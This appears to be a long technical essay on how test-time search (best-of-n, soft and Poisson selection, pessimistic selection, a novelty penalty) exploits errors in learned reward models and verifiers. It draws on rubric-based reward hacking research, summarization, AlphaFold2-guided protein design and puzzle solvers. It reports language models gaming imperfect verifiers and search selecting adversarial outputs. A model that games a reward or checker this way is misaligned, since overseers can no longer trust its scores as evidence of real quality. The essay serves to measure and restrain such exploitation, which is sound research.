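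Kovacs and colleagues tested ensembles that rank the 128 candidates on each metric and select the one with the best average rank. To check the result, they held out whole families of metrics. Translations chosen by ensembles without any XCOMET or CometKiwi metric scored better on those two families than translations chosen by any single metric from outside them. At least one of these ensembles included COMET22, which comes from the same broader line of metrics, so the held-out families were not fully independent. But human raters preferred the best ensemble's translations to greedy ones. In the seller example, the metrics that scored the false translation lower offset the two that scored it higher, and the ensembles chose other translations.

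An ensemble can also do worse than its best member. Ma and colleagues' three-scorer ensemble scored below ImageReward alone in all six categories of a second image benchmark, which tests whether colours, shapes and positions match the prompt. They attribute this to the Aesthetic score, which lowered most of the results when it alone guided the search.

Adding a scorer to the search also means it can no longer serve as an independent check. A developer with five scorers has to decide whether the fifth would be more useful for selecting outputs or for checking the result. The best one to hold out is usually the one whose training data and design differ most from the others. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) points out that images that fool a verifier can be used to train a more robust one. The new verifier would need its own test, because a later search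 can look for errors that the first search did not find.

### Counting wrong credits with a panel of judges

An average score can hide what changed between two answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed measure, developed while training a language model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as stating a particular fact. A verifier decided which criteria each answer met, and its decisions determined the model's reward. Three stronger judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

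At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent with no upward trend. The measure is conservative because all three judges must reject a credit, which leaves out cases where they disagree. It also misses any mistake the judges share with the verifier.

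An evaluator can apply the method to a test-time loop by comparing the loop's answer with the single-pass answer to the same question. The new credits are then the criteria the verifier credits only in the loop's answer.

This adaptation needs a baseline for the same reason the molecule experiment did. For a criterion that holds in 30 per cent of answers, about 21 per cent of the credits given by the verifier from the earlier resampling example would be wrong before any search. Comparing two independently drawn single-pass answers would show the same rate of wrong new credits, even if the judges made no mistakes. Only a higher rate for the loop's answers would indicate that the search selects for the verifier's errors.

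The wrong credits also show why verifiers tend to share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of them by cause. In some cases the answer met only part of a criterion, in others the verifier credited a claim the answer never made, and in the rest it accepted something related but not specific enough. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same share of each model's mistakes. Using one to check the other would therefore risk missing mistakes they share.

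Judges from different families can also share an error because they use the same rubric. When the panel's three judges applied the rubrics to medical questions, they preferred the answers of a model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those of the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so longer answers could earn more credit while containing more mistakes.

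## Human judgement and laboratory tests of optimized outputs

Model judges can share a verifier's mistakes, so some researchers check optimized outputs by asking people to compare them or, for designed proteins, by making them in a laboratory.

### What people preferred as optimization increased

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* contains an early test with human judges. The researchers trained a reward model on about 47,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then optimized several summarizers against it to different degrees. Paid labellers compared each summarizer's output with the summary the post's author wrote.

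Training fits the reward model's scores to the labellers' choices, so that

predicted chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted and actual preferences are therefore on the same scale. A summary that scores 2 points higher than another should win 88 per cent of comparisons. Suppose the single pass wins 40 per cent by both measures, and the loop should win 88 per cent but wins only 60. The predicted improvement is 48 points and the actual improvement is 20, so the exploitation gap is 28 points. (These win rates are invented.)

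In the experiment, light optimization produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimization, people liked the summaries less than predicted, and eventually higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. The researchers printed samples from a summarizer that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Many used the same odd phrases, such as "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp", though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

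This experiment changed the summarizers' weights, so it shows how a loop could be measured without measuring one. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach 250 nats. The researchers also tested best-of-n with fixed weights, up to n = 2,048 (6.6 nats). Selecting by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human summary, reached its best result at a smaller n than selecting by the reward models, and people liked that result much less than the reward models' best.

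In the more recent fixed-weight test by Kovacs and colleagues, human raters found that selecting translations with a single neural metric brought no general improvement. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 with 25 per cent label noise. Such noise reproduces how often people disagree but not which answers they disagree about. The latter mattered for the robot clips that Bakshi and Bose's judge could not tell apart.

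### Biases that raters share with the scorer

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it can learn their biases and exaggerate them. To look for a length bias, the summarization researchers had labellers edit summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, other labellers preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66 per cent of the time (63 in the paper's main text). When an edit made the summary longer, both rates were about 89 per cent.

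To estimate how much length affects human ratings, the researchers fitted a model that uses the two systems' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths to predict which summary people choose. Setting the lengths equal in the model lowered the trained summarizers' estimated win rate against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger summarizer still won about 65 per cent of comparisons. The correction can also remove real improvement, because a longer summary may contain more useful information. It accounts only for features that someone has thought to measure.

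Raters may also apply a different standard from the one researchers intend. In an earlier summarization project, labellers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. So the researchers trained their labellers for the 2020 study and kept checking their judgements. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent. Most batches also included a comparison between the same two sources of summaries, so that a change in the result would show if the labellers' standards were drifting.

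A single overall preference can also hide errors. In one pair the researchers chose as a difficult case, four of seven labellers preferred a summary that misreported the writer's doubts over an accurate one that missed the main point. Asking labellers to rate accuracy and coverage separately, as the researchers did elsewhere in the study, would show each summary's strengths and weaknesses.

Optimized answers may be harder to compare. Two labellers agreed on 71 per cent of pairs of answers from the larger model before optimization against the reward model and on about 60 per cent (standard error 6 points) afterwards. If people truly prefer the loop's answers to the single pass's 55 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference, even if the judgements are independent.

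### Proteins designed to satisfy a structure predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2, a neural network, predicts the shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score for the prediction. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) used this score as a proxy when designing proteins in which several identical chains form a ring. The search started from a random sequence and changed it over a few hundred steps, favouring changes that raised the confidence score and made the ring more symmetrical.

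The researchers chose 150 designs that scored above 0.7 on two confidence measures and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none gave a significant amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre. None of the few that were slightly soluble had both the expected number of chains and the expected structure.

They then kept the designs' backbones, the paths that the chains follow through space, and used ProteinMPNN to generate new sequences for them. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes this network, which was trained to propose a sequence for a given backbone. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 gave high yields, and the median yield for the whole set was 247 milligrams per litre.

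The sequences from the search and those redesigned with ProteinMPNN had both passed the AlphaFold2 check, so AlphaFold2's confidence alone could not explain the difference in solubility. Wicky and colleagues suspect that the search had produced adversarial sequences, which exploit AlphaFold2's errors. The search ran AlphaFold2 hundreds of times per design, whereas the redesign needed only dozens of checks and so had less opportunity to exploit those errors. But ProteinMPNN was also trained on real proteins, so its sequences might have been more soluble even with as many checks as the search.

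The search did find useful backbones. The researchers tried to crystallize 19 redesigned proteins and determined the structures of seven, which typically differed from the designs by only 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The search had therefore produced realistic shapes but unusable sequences, and testing only the original proteins would have missed its real progress.

Dauparas and colleagues also redesigned sequences for ring-shaped proteins whose backbones came from Rosetta, a physics-based design program. These results help separate the value of the AlphaFold2 search from that of the redesign:

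| Backbone | Sequence | Soluble or high yield | Correct number of chains confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 search | AlphaFold2 search | Almost none | None |
| AlphaFold2 search | ProteinMPNN | 74% | At least 22% |
| Rosetta | Rosetta | 40% | None |
| Rosetta | ProteinMPNN | 88% | 28% |

ProteinMPNN improved both kinds of backbone, and the Rosetta backbones did at least as well as those from the AlphaFold2 search, so the search should not be credited with the whole rise from almost none to 74 per cent. The table is not a basis for ranking the methods, because the two groups contain different shapes. The search may still be worthwhile because it produces shapes that differ considerably from known proteins.

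The choice of predictor may also matter. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* describes an earlier search with the predictor trRosetta in which 62 of 129 designs were soluble and had the predicted structure.

### What a second predictor adds

Wicky and colleagues also scored their sequences with an updated version of RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor. Its confidence scores were low for most of the original sequences but high for almost all of the redesigned ones. Like the control classifiers in the molecule experiments, it could have given a warning before anyone made the proteins.

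BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target, checks its designs with a second predictor. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes three stages. BindCraft first adjusts a design to raise the confidence of AlphaFold2-multimer, a version trained on proteins bound together, using the gradient of that confidence. ProteinMPNN or a variant of it then redesigns the parts that do not touch the target. Finally, the version of AlphaFold2 trained on single proteins predicts the structure of the design bound to the target, and BindCraft rejects designs with low confidence or a binding position too far from the original one.

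The single-protein version was not trained on protein complexes, so it cannot repeat errors that the multimer version learned from them. The two versions may still share errors about how single chains fold. Because the single-protein version is part of the search rather than a held-out scorer, generating designs until enough of them pass also selects for its errors.

According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers report that 10 to 100 per cent of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports success rates generally below 1 per cent for older methods. The difference is strong evidence that BindCraft's whole procedure works better, but it doesn't show how much the gradient search contributes.

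Filius, Patsos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, tested BindCraft independently on peptides, which are short chains that usually lack a stable shape of their own. They chose top-ranked candidates for each target and measured binding in the laboratory:

| Target | Peptides tested | Peptides that bound |
|---|---|---|
| MDM2 | 15 | 7 |
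| WDR5, MYC site | 9 | 6 |
| WDR5, WIN site | Up to 10 | 0 |
| PD-1 and PD-L1 | 12 | 0 |

For both WDR5 sites, BindCraft produced 100 candidates and predicted that every one would form a helix, although the natural partners bind as mostly unstructured loops. Six candidates bound at the MYC site and none at the WIN site, a difference that only the experiment revealed. To test whether a loose helix was the problem, Filius and colleagues added chemical links to hold the helix in place. The links made a MYC-site peptide bind about six times more strongly, but the WIN-site peptides still did not bind.

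Laboratory tests can also miss successes. One MDM2 peptide with an unclear binding curve still blocked MDM2's natural partner in a second test.

### Small samples and untested rejects

Seven binders out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 25 to 70 per cent. If a quarter of the top-ranked candidates for a target could bind it, a test of six would still find no binders 18 per cent of the time. The failure of all six peptides tested against each of PD-1 and PD-L1 therefore does not show that BindCraft cannot design peptides for these targets.

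Researchers also usually test only the candidates that the predictors score highest. *Targeting the ERO1A–PDIA1 redox axis in triple-negative breast cancer with AI-designed minibinders* ranked 100 designs that had passed BindCraft's filters, removed near-duplicates and tested the top eight. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* also ranked candidates by predicted binding quality before selecting them. *Artificial initiation codons and engineered initiator tRNAs* relied less on scores and chose 14 of 40 designs for the diversity of their sequences. All 40 were still BindCraft designs, so the test had no comparison group made without the search.

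Preselection makes sense when the aim is to find a working protein, but it doesn't show how well the filter works. If half of the tested designs bind, the rejected ones might bind just as often or almost never. To find out, a laboratory could test a random sample of the rejects. Suppose a search produces 1,000 designs and 100 pass the filter. The laboratory tests 50 from each group, and 25 accepted designs and 2 rejected ones bind. This gives an estimated 50 binders among all the accepted designs and 36 among all the rejected ones, so about 8.6 per cent of the 1,000 designs bind. By these estimates, the filter raises the success rate from 8.6 to 50 per cent but discards about 42 per cent of the binders. The estimate for the rejected designs is rough because it depends on only two successes.

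*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* uses a large experiment to compare filters for protein designs. For each of four targets, the researchers generated about 2 million designs with Rosetta and tested about 20,000. Physics-based filters chose about 15,000 of these, and AlphaFold2's scores, with some additional measures, chose about 5,000. Both groups came from the same pool, so a difference in success would reflect the filters. The experiment would not show the value of searching for designs that optimize AlphaFold2's confidence, because no design came from such a search.

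To measure how much the search itself contributes, a laboratory would also have to make and test designs produced without the search but with the same sequence redesign and filter. If 50 per cent of the designs worked with the search and 30 per cent without it, the laboratory would need about 90 designs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The laboratory should also record how many designs each method had to generate. Suppose one design in ten passes the filter with the search and one in a hundred without it, and in both cases half of the designs that pass bind. The laboratory success rates are equal, but the search produces ten times as many binders per design generated. Most published success rates do not reflect this difference because their denominator is the number of designs tested.

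A laboratory could also make proteins from several points along the same search. Wicky and colleagues tested only sequences with confidence above 0.7. If they had also saved sequences with lower confidence and redesigned half of each group, they could have seen whether yields rose and then fell during the search, and whether the backbones kept improving after the sequences became unusable.

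## What happens when the search is held back

An evaluator can also test for exploitation by holding the loop back and comparing its answers with those from the full search. The evaluator can have the loop draw fewer candidates, take fewer descent steps or sometimes return an answer that did not score highest. The comparison still needs a reference measure. If the restrained loop has a lower proxy score but gives better answers on that measure, the full search's extra score came entirely from exploitation.

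The full search may have exploited the scorer even if restraint makes the answers worse. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, cutting n from 100 to 10 lowers the proxy score by 1.37 and quality by 0.68. Half of the score gained by going from 10 to 100 therefore came from errors, but stopping at 10 would still have made the answers worse. Restraint raises quality only when the harm from errors exceeds the benefit of the extra search.

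### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a gentler version of best-of-n. The loop draws n answers as usual, then picks one at random with probability

P(i) = e^(rᵢ/λ) / (e^(r₁/λ) + … + e^(rₙ/λ))

where r is the proxy score and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes purely random.

Suppose a loop has drawn three answers with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true qualities of 0, 4 and 2. The scorer correctly ranks the first answer last but wrongly ranks the third above the second.

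| λ | Chance of each answer | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% | 2.85 | 2.20 |
| Near zero | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Going from λ = 1 to strict selection raises the score by 0.42 and lowers quality by 0.31, so this last part of the score gain is exploitation. But even at λ = 1, the loop returns the best answer only a quarter of the time. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that best-of-n and most related methods multiply each answer's original probability by a function that never decreases with the score. No such rule can favour the second answer over the third, so none can average more than 3 here. Holding back the search based only on the score reduces the effect of the scorer's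 errors but does not identify them.

The temperature λ limits how hard the loop optimizes the score, no matter how many answers it draws. With λ fixed, drawing more answers brings the loop closer to exponential tilting with weights e^(r/λ), which gives the highest average proxy score possible at a given KL divergence from the generator. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between tilting and a loop that draws n answers is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 100 answers, the bound is 0.13 nats at λ = 0.25, but 55 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful.

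Soft selection can reduce quality considerably when the scorer is reliable enough to follow more closely. In the normal example with n = 100, a temperature of 1 gives an average quality of roughly 0.9, compared with 1.77 for strict selection. Soft selection did help the simulated robots described earlier, whose scorers had deliberate faults.

### A theorem about the turning point

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking in terms of a setting θ, such as n, whose increase raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the generator. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of θ, the true reward is lower than at that value while both keep rising. They call the largest such value the *hacking threshold*. This definition is narrower than exploitation, because the normal example has no threshold even though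 half of every gain comes from errors.

Their theorem describes the possible shapes of the curve of true reward against θ. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the generator's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and requires that:

- a stronger search always shifts probability towards higher percentiles, so that the ratio of its probabilities to those of a weaker search rises with u;
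- the rate at which the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with θ is continuous and also rises with u;
- the true reward is bounded and never negative.

Best-of-n meets the theorem's two conditions on the search. Under the theorem, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Steady improvement is therefore possible, even though the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

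As stated, the theorem is too strong. The table gives the average quality of best-of-n for two invented relationships between percentile and quality. In the first, quality is u − u¹⁰⁰, where u is the percentile written as a fraction. It rises until about the 95th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. In the second, quality is 1 between the 50th and 60th percentiles and between the 99.9th and 99.95th, and zero elsewhere.

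| n | Quality u − u¹⁰⁰ | Two good bands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The second curve meets all the conditions but turns three times. The published proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ. For best-of-n, a single peak follows if quality rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases, as in the first column. That may often be true of real scorers, but an evaluator would have to check it. A fall in quality after n = 2 does not prove that a much larger search would also do badly.

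### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-n offers only coarse control over a short search because n must be a whole number. Khalaf and colleagues' alternative, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many answers. Since μ can be any positive number, the average number of answers, μ + 1, can be set to any value above 1.

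In Best-of-Poisson, the winner falls below percentile x if the one guaranteed answer does, which has probability x, and no extra answer lands above x, which has probability e^(−μ(1−x)), where μ is the average number of extra answers. The product, x·e^(−μ(1−x)), gives the full distribution of the winner's percentile. Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the generator exceeds that of exponential tilting by at most 0.007 nats when both methods have the same average proxy score and scores are evenly spread. It approximates tilting with one setting, whereas soft best-of-n has two. But this comparison concerns the proxy score, and in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments true reward peaked and then fell under Best-of-Poisson, as it did under best-of-n.

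To find the peak, they propose a procedure called HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of answers and give each one both a proxy score and a true reward.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. For a trial value of θ, calculate how much weight the method gives to each percentile and how that weight would change if θ rose slightly.
4. Multiply each change in weight by the true reward at that percentile and add up the results, which gives the slope of the average true reward.
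5. Adjust θ with a standard root-finding method until the slope is zero. For best-of-n, round the result to a whole number.

For best-of-n, a small increase in n moves weight from answers below percentile e^(−1/n) to answers above it. At n = 10 this cutoff is 0.905. In the first column of the table, the loss below the cutoff exactly balances the gain above it, so HedgeTune would return 10. In the second column, the slope is zero at both peaks and at the low point between them, and a root finder might stop at any of the three. With the same labelled answers, an evaluator could use the pool estimator from *WebGPT* to plot the whole curve and see every peak.

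The procedure depends on the true rewards in step 1. Khalaf and colleagues call this labelling a one-time calibration and suggest getting the labels from a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model. Errors in those labels then affect the stopping point. If the search is long, the stopping point also depends on very few labels. At n = 1,000, about seven of 10,000 labelled answers carry half of the weight.

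In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5 per cent reversed, soft best-of-n at its best temperature achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n with the same number of answers, once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on the labels of a gold reward model, following Coste and colleagues. Where the gold score rose and then fell, tuned soft selection reached the peak value and avoided the decline. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection. A well-chosen n would have reached the same peak, so the benefit came mainly from stopping at the right point.

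### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. The answer depends on *coverage*, which measures how readily the generator produces the good answers that an ideal system would give:

C = average of (probability under the ideal system / probability under the generator)

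The average runs over the ideal system's answers. If a generator is right 5 per cent of the time and the ideal system gives only the generator's right answers, each of those answers becomes 20 times more probable, so C = 20. A lower C means better coverage.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N falls short of the ideal system by at most

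C × log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because selection can make any answer up to N times more probable. If all the error is on rare answers, the mean squared error among the selected answers can therefore be Nε², whose square root is ε√N. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.02 at N = 100, 0.40 at N = 700 and 1.01 at N = 10,000.

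Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall grows in proportion to ε√N, up to logarithms, which a rising upper bound alone does not show. In the worst case, even the best choice of N leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while a better method could achieve one proportional to ε. Best-of-N cannot close this gap because increasing N both supplies more good candidates and gives the search more chances to exploit the scorer's errors.

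Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, (score − cutoff) / β)

Larger values of the caution setting β keep the loop closer to the generator. The algorithm draws N answers and sets the cutoff so that their average weight is 1. It then goes through a fresh set of N answers and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. It always accepts an answer with the highest possible score. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one more random draw if it accepts none.

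For example, with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The two lowest-scoring answers are never returned, and the top answer is only three times as likely to be returned as the next. In general, no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as probable as it was under the generator, however large N is. With β = 0.05, a trap that makes up one answer in 1,000 would be returned at most about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent under best-of-1,000.

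With the ideal β, the shortfall is of order ε√C, which is about 0.04 in the numerical example. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Finding the ideal β requires knowing both ε and C. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but the guarantee is only a lower bound on quality. They explain in a footnote that quality can still decay as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

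The experiments used answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models, and three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each cell gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the generator, first for pessimistic selection and then for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
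| GEMMA-RM, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, where the full search made answers worse than no search. Holding the search back removed the damage but left almost no gain, so this scorer was of little use on these problems. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They note that their theory predicts near-optimal results from best-of-N on tasks with right-or-wrong answers if N is chosen well.

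### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Its own "caution" method instead estimates how far to trust the reward model on each answer. Adam Block worked on both papers.

It trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, taken from its first ten layers. The training examples are the generator's own answers to ordinary prompts, without any labels for correctness. The predictor should do well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness:

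cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The loop then returns the answer with the highest cautious score. λ is the strength of the penalty, not a temperature. Calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model again.

The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K prompts and drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct at the best N and at N = 512, with OASST as the reward model. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

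| Selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone rises and then falls by almost 8 points, while accuracy with the combined score falls 1.5 points from its peak. The paper's text describes the combined score's accuracy as improving steadily with N, which this small drop contradicts. It also reports a 15.5 per cent improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but that compares the combined score's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

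Selecting by the penalty alone, without any estimate of quality, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, so the penalty does more than hold back the search. Formatting explains part of this. The prompt asked for the final answer after a particular marker, and the researchers note that the penalty filters out answers that ignore this instruction. In one of their examples, a long wrong answer without the marker fell from first among 1,000 candidates to 996th. If the checker also rejects correct answers with the wrong format, some of the reward model's apparent decline comes from selecting badly formatted answers. To measure this, an evaluator could discard every badly formatted candidate, then run both methods on the rest.

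The evidence that pessimistic selection is too conservative is limited. Huang and colleagues' method rarely beats best-of-N with a well-tuned N, and the researchers who developed caution found it more robust in a direct comparison on GSM8K. Combining caution with pessimistic, soft or Poisson selection gave about the same stability as caution alone. But a smaller β makes the pessimistic method less conservative, and the two methods differ more in the information they use than in how conservative they are. Pessimistic selection treats two answers with the same score identically, while caution can rank the more familiar one higher.

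That extra information helps only if the reward model's worst errors fall on unfamiliar answers. The theoretical analysis in *From Curiosity to Caution* assumes this. It treats answers as normally distributed vectors and assumes the reward model errs only in directions unrelated to true quality, which are the directions the penalty detects. Under these assumptions, caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N). If the reward model instead overrated a common, familiar mistake, the penalty would not stop the loop from choosing that mistake.

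### What restraint requires and what can get past it

| Method | What the developer needs | Real gains it can forgo | Errors that can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | True rewards for a sample of answers | Those on questions where a longer search would help | Faults too rare to appear in the sample |
| Soft best-of-n | A temperature | Those from top-scoring answers that deserve their scores | Overrated answers, which keep the highest weights |
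| Pessimistic selection | A value for β | Those from good answers that the generator rarely produces | Overrated answers, up to a fixed multiple of their original probability |
| Caution | Typical prompts, access to the reward model's layers, and a penalty strength | Those from good answers in an unusual form | Overrated answers that look familiar |

Every method has a setting that developers need reference labels to choose well. Caution trains its predictor without labels, but its accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 ranged from 72.5 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.2 to 81.0 per cent with 0.8. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Without labels, a developer would not have known which setting suited each benchmark.

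The penalty in the caution method is also learned, so a loop can exploit it. When the penalty is subtracted from the reward, the loop favours answers whose combined score is too high, including strange answers that the predictor reproduces well. The researchers saw a related weakness when they gave the predictor the same architecture as the reward model. It reproduced the internal representations more closely, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4 to 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for simpler predictors. They attribute this to the predictor becoming too good at reproducing unfamiliar answers. Accuracy reached at most 74.9 per cent when the penalty was based on a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's layers.

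Pessimistic selection caps how much more probable any answer can become, and the cap holds whatever errors the scorer makes. It also has no learned penalty to exploit. But the cap works only because the candidates are random draws from the generator, so no choice of β restrains a solver that follows the slope of an energy. Caution's penalty could in principle be added to the energy, but the solver would then also follow the slope of the predictor's errors.

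The simplest way to hold back an iterative solver is to run it for fewer steps. To learn whether that helps, the evaluator has to check the solver's answers after several different numbers of steps. Running fewer steps would have hurt Chen and colleagues' Sudoku solver, whose stopping rule detects convergence rather than exploitation.

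## Comparing the loop with a single forward pass

An evaluator can also estimate what an iterative solver's later steps contribute by running it for fewer steps. Cutting the run to one step leaves a single pass, and the difference in accuracy is an estimate of the loop's contribution. But that difference depends on how the developers trained the network, and other reasonable comparisons can give very different results for the same system.

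### Five baselines and the questions they answer

Suppose a puzzle solver refines several starting points over many steps, and a learned scorer then picks one of the finished boards. Together they solve 65 per cent of the puzzles. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Loop's gain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained without the loop | 30% | 35 | What does the whole approach add, in training and at test time? |
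| A larger single-pass model with equal compute | 38% | 27 | Is iteration a better use of computation than extra layers? |
| The same model's first decoded answer | 45% | 20 | What does this trained model gain from running longer? |
| A random pick among the finished boards | 52% | 13 | What does choosing among the boards add? |
| A majority vote among the finished boards | 60% | 5 | What does the learned scorer add to simple counting? |

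Users who already have the trained model need the comparison with its first answer to decide whether longer runs are worthwhile. Developers deciding what to train need the first two rows. The comparison with a random pick splits the 20-point gain over the first answer into 7 points from refining the boards and 13 from choosing among them.

A majority vote has no learned scorer whose errors a search could exploit, but it can still fail. If a solver gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also requires separate attempts to produce identical answers, which rules out essays and most programs.

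Most of these comparisons use recursive puzzle solvers, small networks that repeatedly update an internal state and decode an answer from it. Developers train the update rule directly to produce correct answers, and the updates do not descend an explicit score, so the later steps have no objective to exploit. It is still hard to say how much of the system's accuracy comes from iterating.

### What ARC Prize found in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

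*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a 27-million-parameter solver, and tested it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each ARC task gives two or three examples of a grid before and after some unstated change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid.

In each pass, HRM updates its state with a fast module and a slow module, then produces an answer and a learned signal for whether to stop. An outer loop starts each new pass from the last one's final state. During training, the developers compare the answer with the correct one and adjust the weights after every pass, a method called deep supervision.

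HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 21.0 per cent for a Transformer of the same size that predicted answers directly. The two models differ in both architecture and loop, so this comparison cannot show which difference helped.

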